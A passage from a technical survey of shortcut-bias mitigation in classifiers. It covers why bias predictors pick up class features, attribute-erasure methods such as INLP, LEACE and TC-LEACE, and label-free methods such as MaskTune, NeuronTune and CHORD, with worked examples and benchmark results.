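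Datasets with similar names can differ too. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports 78.0% accuracy for a plain network on CIFAR-10B, a biased version of CIFAR-10 with a skew setting of 0.8. GERNE's best accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the bias attribute is a type of image corruption, is 62.4%. Neither figure is comparable with the 88.4% for CIFAR-10S.

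Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods under one protocol in *VB-Mitigator*, but did not include GBA. For hair colour, they used ResNet-18, as Kurmi and colleagues did, and a training set with 90% skew. Domain Independent training averaged 91.2% across the groups and scored 84.9% on the worst one. The same method averaged 85.1% in the 2022 comparison, below GBA's 87.0%. The difference in skew may explain the gap between the method's two averages, or Kurmi and colleagues may have run a weaker version of it.

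Even under a shared protocol, a method can do badly because the settings don't suit it. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 is 66.4% in Sarridis and colleagues' runs, 78.6% in the figures that Asaad and colleagues use, and 91.4% in those that *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* uses. This 25-point spread is larger than any lead GBA has over a rival that uses the same labels, except its lead over Domain Independent training on Colored MNIST.

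## Why even an accurate bias predictor points at the wrong features, 2022

GBA assumes that when the bias predictor is correct, it used bias features, which is doubtful for any single prediction on skewed data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that even a predictor that is right on every image can rely partly on class features, although it couldn't be right every time from the animal alone. Their proof covers two older methods of removing an attribute, but it also bears on gradient masks.

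### A perfect predictor that still uses the animal

Kumar and colleagues chose conditions that favour the predictor. The network's features are fixed and divide cleanly into class features f_c and bias features f_b. The bias features alone separate grey images from coloured ones with 100% accuracy, so class features cannot improve on them. The predictor is linear, with the score

s = w_b · f_b + w_c · f_c

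where w_b and w_c are its weights. It outputs "grey" when s is positive and "coloured" when s is negative.

Many choices of weights classify every training image correctly. The proof assumes that training finds the predictor with the largest *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary (where s = 0) to the nearest training example. This is reasonable because a linear classifier trained with the usual logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

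Now take the max-margin predictor that uses only bias features. The training examples closest to its boundary are its margin points. Let y be +1 for a grey image and −1 for a coloured one. The lemma is that if some direction ε satisfies

y (ε · f_c) > 0 for every margin point

then the max-margin predictor on all the features has w_c ≠ 0. The class features only have to indicate the right colour on those few examples, and they can be wrong on all the others.

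An invented example with two features shows why. Let a measure the animal, positive for deer and negative for horses, and let g measure greyness, positive for grey images and negative for coloured ones. Suppose that colour is fainter in the aligned images:

| Images | a | g | Distance to boundary, using g only | Distance to boundary, using a + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey deer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
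| Coloured horses | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Coloured deer | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Grey horses | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both predictors are right on every image. The one that uses only g has a margin of 1, while the one that gives equal weight to the animal and the colour has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. Training to maximise the margin therefore produces a colour predictor that is correct on every image but depends on the animal as much as on the colour.

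The proof tilts the colour-only predictor slightly towards the class features. If the weight on g drops from 1 to 0.99, the weight on a can rise from 0 to 0.14 without changing the length of the weight vector. A grey deer's distance from the boundary falls by 0.01 from the first change and rises by 0.14 from the second. A coloured deer's distance falls from 3 to 2.83, which doesn't matter because it is still far from the boundary.

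With 950 grey deer and only 50 coloured ones, the deer with the faintest colour cues will usually be grey, because there are more of them. Skew therefore makes the lemma's condition likely to hold, but doesn't guarantee it. If some of the coloured deer were at (1, −1), as close to the boundary as the grey deer, the best predictor would ignore the animal. Kumar and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the bias feature is a single number, as it is here.

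### Removing the predictor's direction

Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, removes an attribute from the features of a trained network. It trains a linear bias predictor, deletes the direction that this predictor uses, trains a new predictor on the remaining features, and repeats. If ŵ is the predictor's weight vector scaled to length 1, each step is

f ← f − (ŵ · f) ŵ

If the predictor used only colour, this step would set g to zero and leave a unchanged. The max-margin predictor in the example has ŵ = (0.71, 0.71), so the step replaces a with (a − g)/2 and g with (g − a)/2.

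Suppose the main classifier was clean: it used only a and ignored colour, so every deer scored 1. After one step of INLP, coloured deer score 2 and grey deer score 0, so the procedure has made the classifier depend on colour, which it was meant to prevent. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing and prove that later steps cannot undo it, because a projection discards information.

After the first step, all the images lie on a single line, from grey horses at (−2, 2) through the aligned images at (0, 0) to coloured deer at (2, −2). The second predictor can only use the direction of that line, and deleting that direction moves every image to (0, 0). More generally, each step shortens the feature vectors as long as the new predictor uses a direction that the earlier ones did not cover, so enough steps can erase all the information.

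### An adversary that cannot see the difference

For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues again keep the original features fixed but add a trainable linear layer that feeds both the classifier and the bias predictor. In their proof, they reduce this layer's output to a single number, ζ, because a linear classifier with two classes uses only one direction.

This time, suppose that the animal is fainter in the aligned images. Grey deer are at (1, 1), coloured horses at (−1, −1), coloured deer at (3, −1) and grey horses at (−3, 1). The table compares two layers:

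| Layer | Grey deer | Coloured deer | Coloured horses | Grey horses | Class margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = a | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| ζ = 0.71a + 0.71g | 1.41 | 1.41 | −1.41 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

Either layer lets the classifier separate deer from horses perfectly. The bias predictor can only multiply ζ by a constant, so with either layer the best it can do is output "grey" for deer and "coloured" for horses, which is right 95% of the time. You can't tell from its accuracy that the second layer contains colour. The classifier does better with the second layer because the margin is larger, but a new grey horse at (−0.5, 2) would get a ζ of 1.06 and be labelled "deer".

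Adversarial training also takes the bias predictor's loss into account, and that loss might still favour the first layer. Kumar and colleagues prove that the combined loss can also favour the second layer under two further conditions. First, the class and the attribute must agree on the clean classifier's margin points. Second, the bias features must predict the class on those points more strongly than they predict the attribute on the bias predictor's own margin points. When both conditions hold, the clean solution is not a stable end point of training. The second condition is hard to check on a real network, so this part of the theory is more useful for explaining how adversarial training can fail than for predicting when it will.

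### Starting from a clean classifier

It is hard to tell whether a removal method deleted the right features when nobody knows which features the classifier used. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a classifier that doesn't use the bias attribute, which they train only on examples with the same attribute value, such as sentences without negation words. As a simple sanity check, a removal method should not make this clean classifier use the bias.

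They measure reliance on the bias with a *spuriousness score*,

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on bias-conflicting examples and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. The classifier in the running example is 65% accurate on conflicting images. If a clean one were 90% accurate, ψ would be |1 − 65/90| = 0.28. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers measured whether an attribute was still *present* in the features, while the spuriousness score measures its effect on predictions.

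One weakness of the score is that any damage to the classifier raises it. A classifier reduced to random guessing would score |1 − 50/90| = 0.44 without using colour at all. Kumar and colleagues compared the score with a more direct measure on synthetic sentences, where they could alter the attribute and record how much the predicted probability changed. The correlation was 0.83 with 10% label noise and 0.95 with 30%, though the p-values suggest each figure comes from only about six data points.

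They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Class to predict | Bias attribute |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains number words | Sentence length |

For each of the first three, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 examples. They varied the correlation κ, the share of all examples that are bias-aligned, from 0.5 (no link) upwards.

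INLP failed the check badly. The classifiers were clean, so removing the attribute should have made no difference. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every κ except 0.5, and on the two Twitter datasets it fell below 60% at the same values of κ. On the synthetic sentences it fell to 50% at every κ, sooner when κ was higher. The feature vectors became shorter on the real datasets, but their lengths did not approach zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because those networks also contain features unrelated to the attribute, which INLP does not remove.

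A common safeguard is to stop INLP when the main classifier's accuracy starts to drop. On the synthetic sentences at κ = 0.8, this would have left a classifier whose predicted probability changed by about 25% when sentence length changed, although the classifier had not used length at the start. Stopping early leaves the network in the mixed state, where class features already carry some of the bias.

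These tests may overstate the damage in use, because the main classifier stayed frozen while its features changed. When Kumar and colleagues retrained the classifier after every step, the damage was smaller, but accuracy still dropped by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8, and early stopping on the synthetic sentences at κ = 0.8 left a change of about 10%. Short training may also explain some of the damage on the real datasets. Each bias predictor was trained on only one pass through the data before INLP deleted its direction, which may have made it rely more on class features.

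Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI at every κ, though it stayed well above zero, and brought no significant reduction on the Twitter datasets. Kumar and colleagues tried a range of adversarial strengths, and none brought the score to zero. The bias predictor's accuracy stopped falling at a level that rose with κ. This would happen even if the network had removed every bias feature, because the class features still predict the attribute. The predictor's accuracy therefore cannot show whether the removal worked.

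Clean classifiers also began to use the bias after adversarial training, on both MultiNLI and the synthetic sentences. The MultiNLI result is ambiguous because ordinary training on the same skewed data produces even higher spuriousness scores, so the data alone could have corrupted the clean classifier. The synthetic sentences give better evidence that adversarial training was the cause. With 10% or 30% label noise, ordinary training left the spuriousness score at zero, while adversarial training raised it. Dropout reduced the problem.

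### When GBA's correctness check never applies

In the two-feature example, the bias predictor is always right, so GBA's indicator q is +1 for every image, and the full rule, GBA-c and naive masking all produce the same mask. The correctness check was supposed to detect a predictor that uses the animal, but it can't detect this one because the predictor never makes a mistake.

The effect is easiest to see with the four features from the earlier GBA example, "deer", "horse", "grey" and "coloured". Give the colour features a strength of 3 in conflicting images and 1 in aligned ones, and leave the animal features at 1. The max-margin predictor is then, apart from an overall scale,

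grey logit = deer − horse + grey − coloured

For a grey deer, the gradients of "deer" and "grey" are both positive, so the mask deletes both and the classifier receives nothing. The same happens with a coloured horse. For a coloured deer, the winning logit is "coloured", so the mask deletes "coloured" and keeps "deer". For a grey horse, it keeps "horse". The classifier therefore gets information about the animal from only 100 of the 2,000 training images. A predictor that used only colour would have left that information in all of them.

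This is less harmful than naive masking with a predictor that is often wrong, which can entrench the original shortcut. The classifier can still learn the right rule if 100 images are enough. But it loses class features on aligned images, which a better predictor was supposed to prevent.

The lemma shows only that the weight on class features is not zero, so it could be tiny. Even a tiny weight matters for GBA, because the mask ignores the size of a gradient. The lemma also gives a reason to expect such weights, because training can favour them even when they don't improve accuracy.

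Applying the lemma to gradient masks is an inference, because Kumar and colleagues analysed only INLP and adversarial training. They only conjecture that other methods based on such predictors will fail in similar ways. Their lemma also assumes fixed features and a linear predictor, while GBA trains the features, the classifier and the bias predictor together. In an ordinary CIFAR-10S network, where Wang and colleagues' linear predictor predicted the colour correctly 99.0% of the time, GBA's correctness check would apply to about one image in a hundred. By the end of GBA training, though, GBA's bias predictor was wrong on almost all conflicting images. The lemma therefore probably describes the early stages of training better than the final network.

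### Erasing an attribute without training a predictor

A predictor of the bias attribute may pick up class directions when the attribute and the class are correlated. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) addresses this problem by fitting the bias and class predictors at the same time, assuming that their directions are perpendicular.

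*LEACE* (2023) dispenses with the predictor altogether. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess about an attribute exactly when every attribute value has the same average features. Grey and coloured images must therefore have the same mean. The method, also called LEACE, achieves this with a formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − mean)

Here x is the feature vector, W rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the attribute groups differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. This edit changes the features less than any other linear edit that equalises the means. In a test on parts of speech in BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some information about the attribute, while LEACE removed 17.

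This avoids the damage from repeated projections, but the means themselves are skewed. In the first two-feature example, with 95% skew, grey images average (0.9, 1.1) and coloured images average (−0.9, −1.1). The groups differ in animal nearly as much as in colour, so LEACE has to delete a direction that contains both. What remains is some multiple of 1.1a − 0.9g:

| Images | 1.1a − 0.9g |
|---|---|
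| Grey deer | 0.2 |
| Coloured deer | 3.8 |
| Coloured horses | −0.2 |
| Grey horses | −3.8 |

Grey and coloured images now both have an average score of zero. But grey deer have almost the same score as coloured horses, and among deer alone the score predicts the colour perfectly.

Bias can return when a classifier is refitted to edited features. In a test on short biographies, a classifier predicted each person's profession from BERT's features. Bias was measured as the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly. LEACE reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited features, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference rose again to 0.158.

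*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) tries to protect information about the class label by also requiring that the edit not change the covariance between the features and the label. The paper also proves that if two edits delete the same directions, linear classifiers refitted without regularisation after each edit make identical predictions. The extra requirement therefore matters only if the classifier stays frozen or is trained with a penalty on large weights.

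*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty arises whatever formula is used. When class and attribute are linked, any features that still help a linear predictor identify the class also help one predict the attribute, either overall or within at least one class. The paper's remedy, TC-LEACE, allows the attribute to be predictable overall and equalises the means only within each class, much as Reimers and colleagues did during training. In the example, grey and coloured deer differ by (0, 4), as do grey and coloured horses, so TC-LEACE deletes g and leaves the animal feature unchanged.

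He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The class was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Measure | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
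| Detecting a tube within each class, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a tube within each class, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

Erasing within classes, as TC-LEACE does, recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that LEACE had lost, and the best attacker did no better against it than against LEACE. That attacker could use a nonlinear network, which neither method is meant to stop. TC-LEACE is also limited by a shortage of conflicting examples. The linear attacker did slightly better against it than against LEACE, probably because only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate the direction well.

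The advantage also depends on a strong link between class and attribute. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly linked, the improvement in class prediction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most strongly linked third of the pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when the model compared examples with different attribute values.

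Some newer methods still train a predictor. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) use the signal from a classifier that predicts the attribute, but restrict each change to directions in which natural features vary. This is meant to limit damage to correlated information, and they report a better balance between removing the attribute and preserving the rest. The restriction doesn't change what the predictor relies on, so on skewed data the signal can still point towards class features. Kumar and colleagues suggest avoiding the predictor by creating pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute, such as a deer photograph and its grey copy, and training the network to represent both the same way. This is easy for colour, but attributes such as gender or race require convincing pairs that cover every way the attribute affects the input.

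## Masking when nobody has labelled the bias, 2020 to 2026

GBA needs the bias attribute of every training image, so someone has to suspect the shortcut before training starts. People discover many shortcuts only after a model has failed. Methods without attribute labels instead use a *biased classifier*, which predicts "deer" or "horse" but relies on colour as much as possible.

This changes what a mistake means. Suppose a purely biased classifier computes

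deer score = grey − coloured

A classifier that relies on colour wrongly outputs "deer" for a grey horse. GBA's correctness rule would treat this mistake as a sign that the classifier had used the animal itself, so it would reverse the gradients and keep the "grey" feature. But the classifier used colour, just as it does for a grey deer. The mistake shows that the image is bias-conflicting, not which features the classifier used. Naive masking, which always suppresses the features the classifier relies on, is therefore the right rule for such a classifier. However, it is difficult to get a classifier biased enough for naive masking to be safe.

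### Making a classifier more biased

Nam and colleagues started from the order in which networks learn. When colour is the shortcut for digits, the loss on aligned images quickly drops to almost zero. The loss on conflicting images rises at first, and starts to fall only once the aligned images are nearly finished. *Learning from Failure* exaggerates this head start by training the biased classifier with generalized cross-entropy,

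GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. The gradient of the new loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so an image counts for less when the network finds it hard.

For example, a grey deer might have p = 0.9 and a coloured deer p = 0.01. Under ordinary cross-entropy, they raise the score for "deer" with strengths of 0.10 and 0.99, so the conflicting image has about ten times as much effect. Under the new loss with q = 0.7, the strengths are 0.09 and 0.04, so the coloured deer does little to reduce the classifier's reliance on colour.

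The main network trains at the same time, with each image weighted by

W = CE_b / (CE_b + CE_m)

where CE_b and CE_m are the ordinary losses of the biased classifier and the main network on that image. If the biased classifier gives a grey deer a 98% chance of being a deer and the main network gives it 80%, W is 0.08. If the two networks give a coloured deer 5% and 50%, W is 0.81. With 950 grey deer and 50 coloured ones, the grey deer would then have about twice the total weight of the coloured deer, instead of 19 times.

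The method depended on training the biased classifier with generalized cross-entropy. On Colored MNIST with 99% skew, the full method was 74.0% accurate on digits whose colour was not linked to their label. When Nam and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than the 50.3% of a network without debiasing. A classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy learned enough about digits to classify roughly half the conflicting images correctly, so its mistakes no longer identified them reliably. The classifier trained with generalized cross-entropy was close to random guessing on those images, so its mistakes identified many more of them.

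In Nam and colleagues' own runs on CelebA hair colour, accuracy on conflicting images rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. They also collected photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on rock walls, and tested on the same actions elsewhere, where accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

A method that trains without bias labels may still use them to choose its settings. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) lists two worst-group accuracies for Learning from Failure on CelebA. The method reaches 77.2% when it is tuned on validation images with group labels (class and attribute), but 24.4% when it is tuned without them. Plain training reaches 47.2%.

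Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, removes the need to stop training early by applying a fixed disturbance to each training image after training has finished. Predictions flip far more often for conflicting images than for others, because the network has fitted the conflicting images one by one instead of by a shared rule. Rebalancing the data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

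### Hiding what the network looked at

These methods decide how much an image counts, and leave the network to work out which features in it matter. MaskTune acts on the evidence itself. It treats an ordinarily trained network as the biased classifier and hides whatever that network used:

- Train a network in the usual way.
- For each training image, compute a heat map with a variant of Grad-CAM, showing how much each region contributed to the predicted class.
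- Set to zero all pixels whose value on the map is more than two standard deviations above that image's average.
- Fine-tune the same network on the masked images for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a low learning rate.

This is naive masking, because the heat map follows the network's prediction whether or not it is correct. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues limit the fine-tuning because longer training or larger steps made the network forget what it had learned earlier.

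The first MaskTune experiment used handwritten digits sorted into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. In training, 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones had a small blue square in the corner. In testing, only the high digits had the square. MaskTune was 98.3% accurate, while masking a random window in each image gave 59.1%, so the choice of region mattered. With two coloured squares as separate shortcuts, one round of masking gave only 24.7% accuracy. A second round, which kept the first masks and added new ones, raised it to 97.0%.

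On CelebA hair colour, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0% without any group labels, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, most of the improvement came from correcting the dataset. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found images with extra birds in the background, and landbirds labelled as waterbirds. Correcting these errors raised the plain network's worst-group accuracy from the published 60% to 80.8%, and MaskTune then raised it to 86.4%. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the corrected images.

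Masking pixels, like penalising them, helps little with the grey deer, whose colour is in every pixel. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list a similar case as a limitation, in which some cameras and medical devices slightly shift every pixel value in some images.

### When the network was already looking at the bird

MaskTune is based on the assumption that the regions a network uses most are the misleading ones. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Decompose-and-Compose* by comparing average heat-map scores in different parts of the image. In Dominoes, each image combines a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit that serves as the shortcut. A network with standard training attended more to the digit there, but on Waterbirds it attended more to the bird than to the background. In both datasets, the difference was larger in images that the network classified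 with low loss. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues conclude that a network attends more to whichever part makes the class easier to predict across the whole dataset.

On Waterbirds, then, MaskTune's masks probably fall mostly on birds. Masking the object could introduce a bias. For example, if a classifier recognises deer by their antlers in photographs where the background is the shortcut, the mask hides the antlers and leaves the background. The background still gives the right answer in 95% of the training images, so fine-tuning may teach the network a shortcut it had not been using.

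Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept that some newly discovered features may be spurious, but they expect a network that uses more features to be more robust anyway. To test whether masking does harm where nobody knows of a shortcut, they ran MaskTune on ImageNet, and accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%. Some classes improved greatly, such as missiles, which rose from 25% to 80%. Since overall accuracy fell, other classes must have lost more in total than these gained. The test suggests that masking does little harm to average accuracy, but it doesn't show what happens to a clean classifier when a strong shortcut is available.

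MaskTune improved accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, so hiding the birds can't have done serious harm there. The masks cover only the highest-scoring part of each saliency map, and the rest of the bird may be enough to learn from. The network may also have relied on the background in a minority of images, which the average scores would not show.

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues split each low-loss image into the part that the network attends to and the rest, then paste together parts from images of different classes to create conflicting examples. They try both assumptions, that the network attends to the class and that it attends to the shortcut, and keep the one that works better on validation data. This is more cautious than MaskTune's fixed assumption, but it requires validation images that can expose the shortcut.

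### Comparing an image with a conflicting partner

A biased classifier can also help locate the features that the main network should use more. *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (Park, Chung and Choo, CVPR 2024) pairs each training image with an image of the same class that probably conflicts with the bias. A grey deer, for example, might be paired with a coloured deer. The two images have little in common besides their class, so the features they share are probably class features.

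To find partners, Park and colleagues briefly train several biased classifiers and take as candidates the images that most of them get wrong. They then track each candidate's loss in another biased classifier. If the loss falls below its early level, they drop the candidate, since it evidently contains a bias that classifier has learned. On BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, 95.6% of the candidates whose loss fell were aligned.

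The main network turns both images into grids of features. For each region n of the first image, the method finds the most similar region of the partner and computes two numbers:

- c measures how similar the two regions are, with a maximum of 1.
- r = (2E′ / (E′ + E))^τ, where E and E′ are the Grad-CAM importance of the region in the first image and in the partner, and τ sets how strongly the difference counts.

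It then multiplies the features of region n by the larger of c·r and 1. Suppose the antlers match well, with c = 0.9, and the network relies on them heavily in the coloured deer (E′ = 0.8) but hardly in the grey one (E = 0.2). With τ = 1, r is 1.6 and the weight is 1.44. If the two E values were swapped, c·r would be 0.36 and the weight would be 1. Unlike a mask, this weight can strengthen features but never suppress them. Two extra loss terms train the network to bring its ordinary features closer to the strengthened ones and to classify correctly from the strengthened ones. Once trained, the network needs neither the partner nor the biased classifiers.

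In BFFHQ, the class is young or old and the bias attribute is gender, since most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. When 1% of the training images conflicted with this pattern, accuracy on conflicting test images rose from 61.0% to 77.6%. An improved version of Learning from Failure reached 75.1%. On a version of Waterbirds with the same skew, accuracy averaged over the two classes rose from 58.1% to 65.2%. This average isn't comparable with MaskTune's figure, which is worst-group accuracy. Park and colleagues report the best test accuracy of each run, which inflates all their numbers somewhat.

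Strengthening the shared features contributed little of the improvement. Without the two extra loss terms, accuracy was 76.9% on BFFHQ and 63.8% on Waterbirds, so the terms added 0.6 and 1.4 points, which is about the variation between runs. Choosing the right partners mattered more. When Park and colleagues drew partners at random from the whole training set, BFFHQ accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 77.1% for selected partners under the same conditions.

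Many of the selected partners were still bias-aligned. On BFFHQ, the final pool held 50% of all conflicting images and 0.46% of all aligned ones. Because aligned images are 99 times as common, they made up nearly half the pool. On Waterbirds, the same calculation gives about three aligned partners for every conflicting one. The method partly compensates by giving more weight to partners whose loss has risen most, but many Waterbirds pairs must still share the background as well as the bird.

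### Neurons that are active when the network is wrong

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, do without a separate biased classifier. They compare a trained network's right and wrong predictions on validation images, and work with the features just before the last layer, one neuron per feature. For each class and each neuron they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images

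using the size of the activation without its sign. If δ is positive for any class, they set the neuron to zero for every image. They then retrain the last layer on the training data, with equal numbers from each class, and leave the rest of the network alone.

On Waterbirds, the landbirds that a biased network misclassifies are mostly those pictured over water. If a neuron that responds to water has a median activation of 2.0 on the misclassified landbirds and 0.3 on the correctly classified ones, its δ for landbirds is 1.7 and the method removes it. For waterbirds, the same neuron has a negative δ because it is more active in correct predictions, so the method has to remove a neuron even if its δ is positive in only one class.

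The rule assumes that mistakes come from the bias, but an unbiased classifier makes mistakes too, perhaps on horses with antler-like branches behind their heads. Its antler neuron would be more active on those horses than on others, so the rule would delete it, and the classifier could no longer use it to recognise deer. NeuronTune also shares GBA's weakness of using only the sign of the score. A neuron unrelated to class or bias will often have a slightly positive δ by chance, so the method probably discards many harmless neurons.

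Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 83.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 92.0%. Zheng and colleagues choose the final version of the network without group labels, by summing the magnitudes of all the δ scores and preferring a high total.

They also ran the controls that GBA lacked. Retraining the last layer on balanced classes without removing neurons gave 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA, so suppression accounts for most of the gain on CelebA and about half on Waterbirds. Using mistakes on the training images to select neurons gave only 78.0% and 58.5%, probably because the network had memorised many of those images.

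Another control varied the strength of the mask on CelebA, in a version that used half the validation images for retraining. Removing the chosen neurons completely gave 87.3%. Multiplying them by 0.2 gave 71.5%, slightly worse than the 73.0% from leaving them unchanged. Partial damping probably fails because the retrained layer can undo it by learning weights five times as large. A soft mask in front of a trainable layer therefore needs something else to prevent the layer from compensating.

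### When the biased classifier learns the class as well

Every method described so far depends on mistakes, losses or heat maps that reflect the bias more than the class. Ghaddar's self-debiasing method for text had problems when its biased classifier learned the real task too well. Kuang and colleagues found a more general cause of this problem, which is not visible on most benchmarks.

Kuang and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST in which only one of the ten colours was strongly linked to a digit. Most images were then neither aligned with the bias nor in conflict with it, so the biased classifier had to learn digits to classify them, and it did so with low loss. Learning from Failure treats low loss as a sign of bias, so it gave these images little weight, although they are the best evidence about digits. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 89.8% for plain training. When the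 data had no bias, its accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 94.1% for plain training.

The proposed remedy, *Debias in Destruction*, destroys the class features in the images given to the biased classifier. For most image datasets, it cuts each picture into patches and shuffles them, which breaks up shapes but preserves colours and textures. In the deer and horse data, a shuffled grey deer would still be grey, but its antlers would be unrecognisable. The main network still trains on intact images.

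The table shows average accuracy on balanced test sets:

| Training data | Plain | Learning from Failure | With shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, every colour strongly linked | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Colored MNIST, one colour strongly linked | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Colored MNIST, no bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, every corruption strongly linked | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.6% |
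| Corrupted CIFAR-10, one corruption strongly linked | 65.1% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, no bias | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

Where the bias is strong and affects every image, shuffling adds 2.5 to 3.4 points. Elsewhere it adds up to 26 points, but nearly all of that gain reverses harm done by the debiasing, and the result is still slightly or clearly below plain training. For someone who doesn't know whether the data are biased, shuffling makes debiasing less risky, but there is still no gain over plain training if the bias is mild.

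The remedy also requires knowing what to destroy. For CelebA, where the class is hair colour, shuffling would leave the class intact, so Kuang and colleagues removed the colour instead. Adding this step to *Just Train Twice*, which trains one network, then another with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6%. Results from shuffling can also depend heavily on patch width. In the Corrupted CIFAR-10 test with one linked corruption, patches eight pixels wide gave the 63.1% in the table, but widths of two, four and sixteen gave 53.7% to 55.4%, hardly better than no shuffling.

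### Testing a suspected bias before acting on it

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced CHORD, the strongest of these methods, in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. CHORD separates two steps that the earlier methods combine, proposing where a bias might be and checking whether it affects the network. The proposals come from the network itself and from other pretrained networks (six for most of the image tests), since a background that one network fails to separate from the bird may be clearly distinct in another.

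CHORD keeps the main network's feature extractor fixed and works as follows:

- In each network's feature space, it computes the average of every class and splits the class in two. Images closer to another class's average than to their own are "outliers".
- It carries each split back to the main network's features and learns one scale factor per feature. The factors pull both halves of each class towards the midpoint between them, which damps features that differ between the halves.
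- It looks at the images that are outliers in the main network, and keeps those that end up closest to their own class after the scaling.
- It retrains the last layer on the scaled features from the main network's own split. Half of each batch comes from the images that it kept and half from ordinary members of each class.

The third step is a kind of *mask condition* based on whether suppressing the suspected features moves an image back to its labelled class, rather than on whether a bias model was right. If a split separates deer by something irrelevant, suppressing that difference should move few coloured deer back to their labelled class, so the split contributes little or nothing.

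| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4% (corrected images) | 78.0% |
| NeuronTune | none | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| CHORD | none | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

On these two benchmarks, discovery without labels has caught up with Group DRO. Elsewhere the results are mixed. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays from 31.2% to 71.4%, compared with 74.5% for Group DRO, and reached 75.3% on natural language inference, compared with 77.7%. It did much better than Group DRO at detecting toxic comments, with 80.5% compared with 69.9%. It also did better on two collections of emotional speech, though Li and colleagues did not tune Group DRO there.

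The extra networks contribute real information. On CelebA, CHORD reached 84.3% accuracy with only the main network's own split, and adding the six other networks' splits raised this to 89.1%. Replacing those six with random splits of the same size lowered accuracy to 75.3%, so the check lets some bad proposals through, and enough of them lower accuracy.

The Waterbirds results overstate how well NeuronTune and CHORD would work for someone with only skewed data. NeuronTune selects its neurons on the validation images, and CHORD also retrains the last layer on them. Sagawa and colleagues built that validation set with each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so the background doesn't predict the kind of bird. Neither method uses the group labels, but both use this balanced set. CelebA is the better test because its validation portraits are about as skewed as its training portraits.

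Both methods also leave the feature extractor unchanged, so any later layer can still use the background. *BiasFlow* (2026) warns that high worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network's internal features have lost the bias attribute. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the extractor must also have already learned the class features. If ordinary training never taught the network to represent antlers, retraining its last layer cannot add them.

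## Suppressing image patches, directions and subnetworks in training, 2023 to 2026

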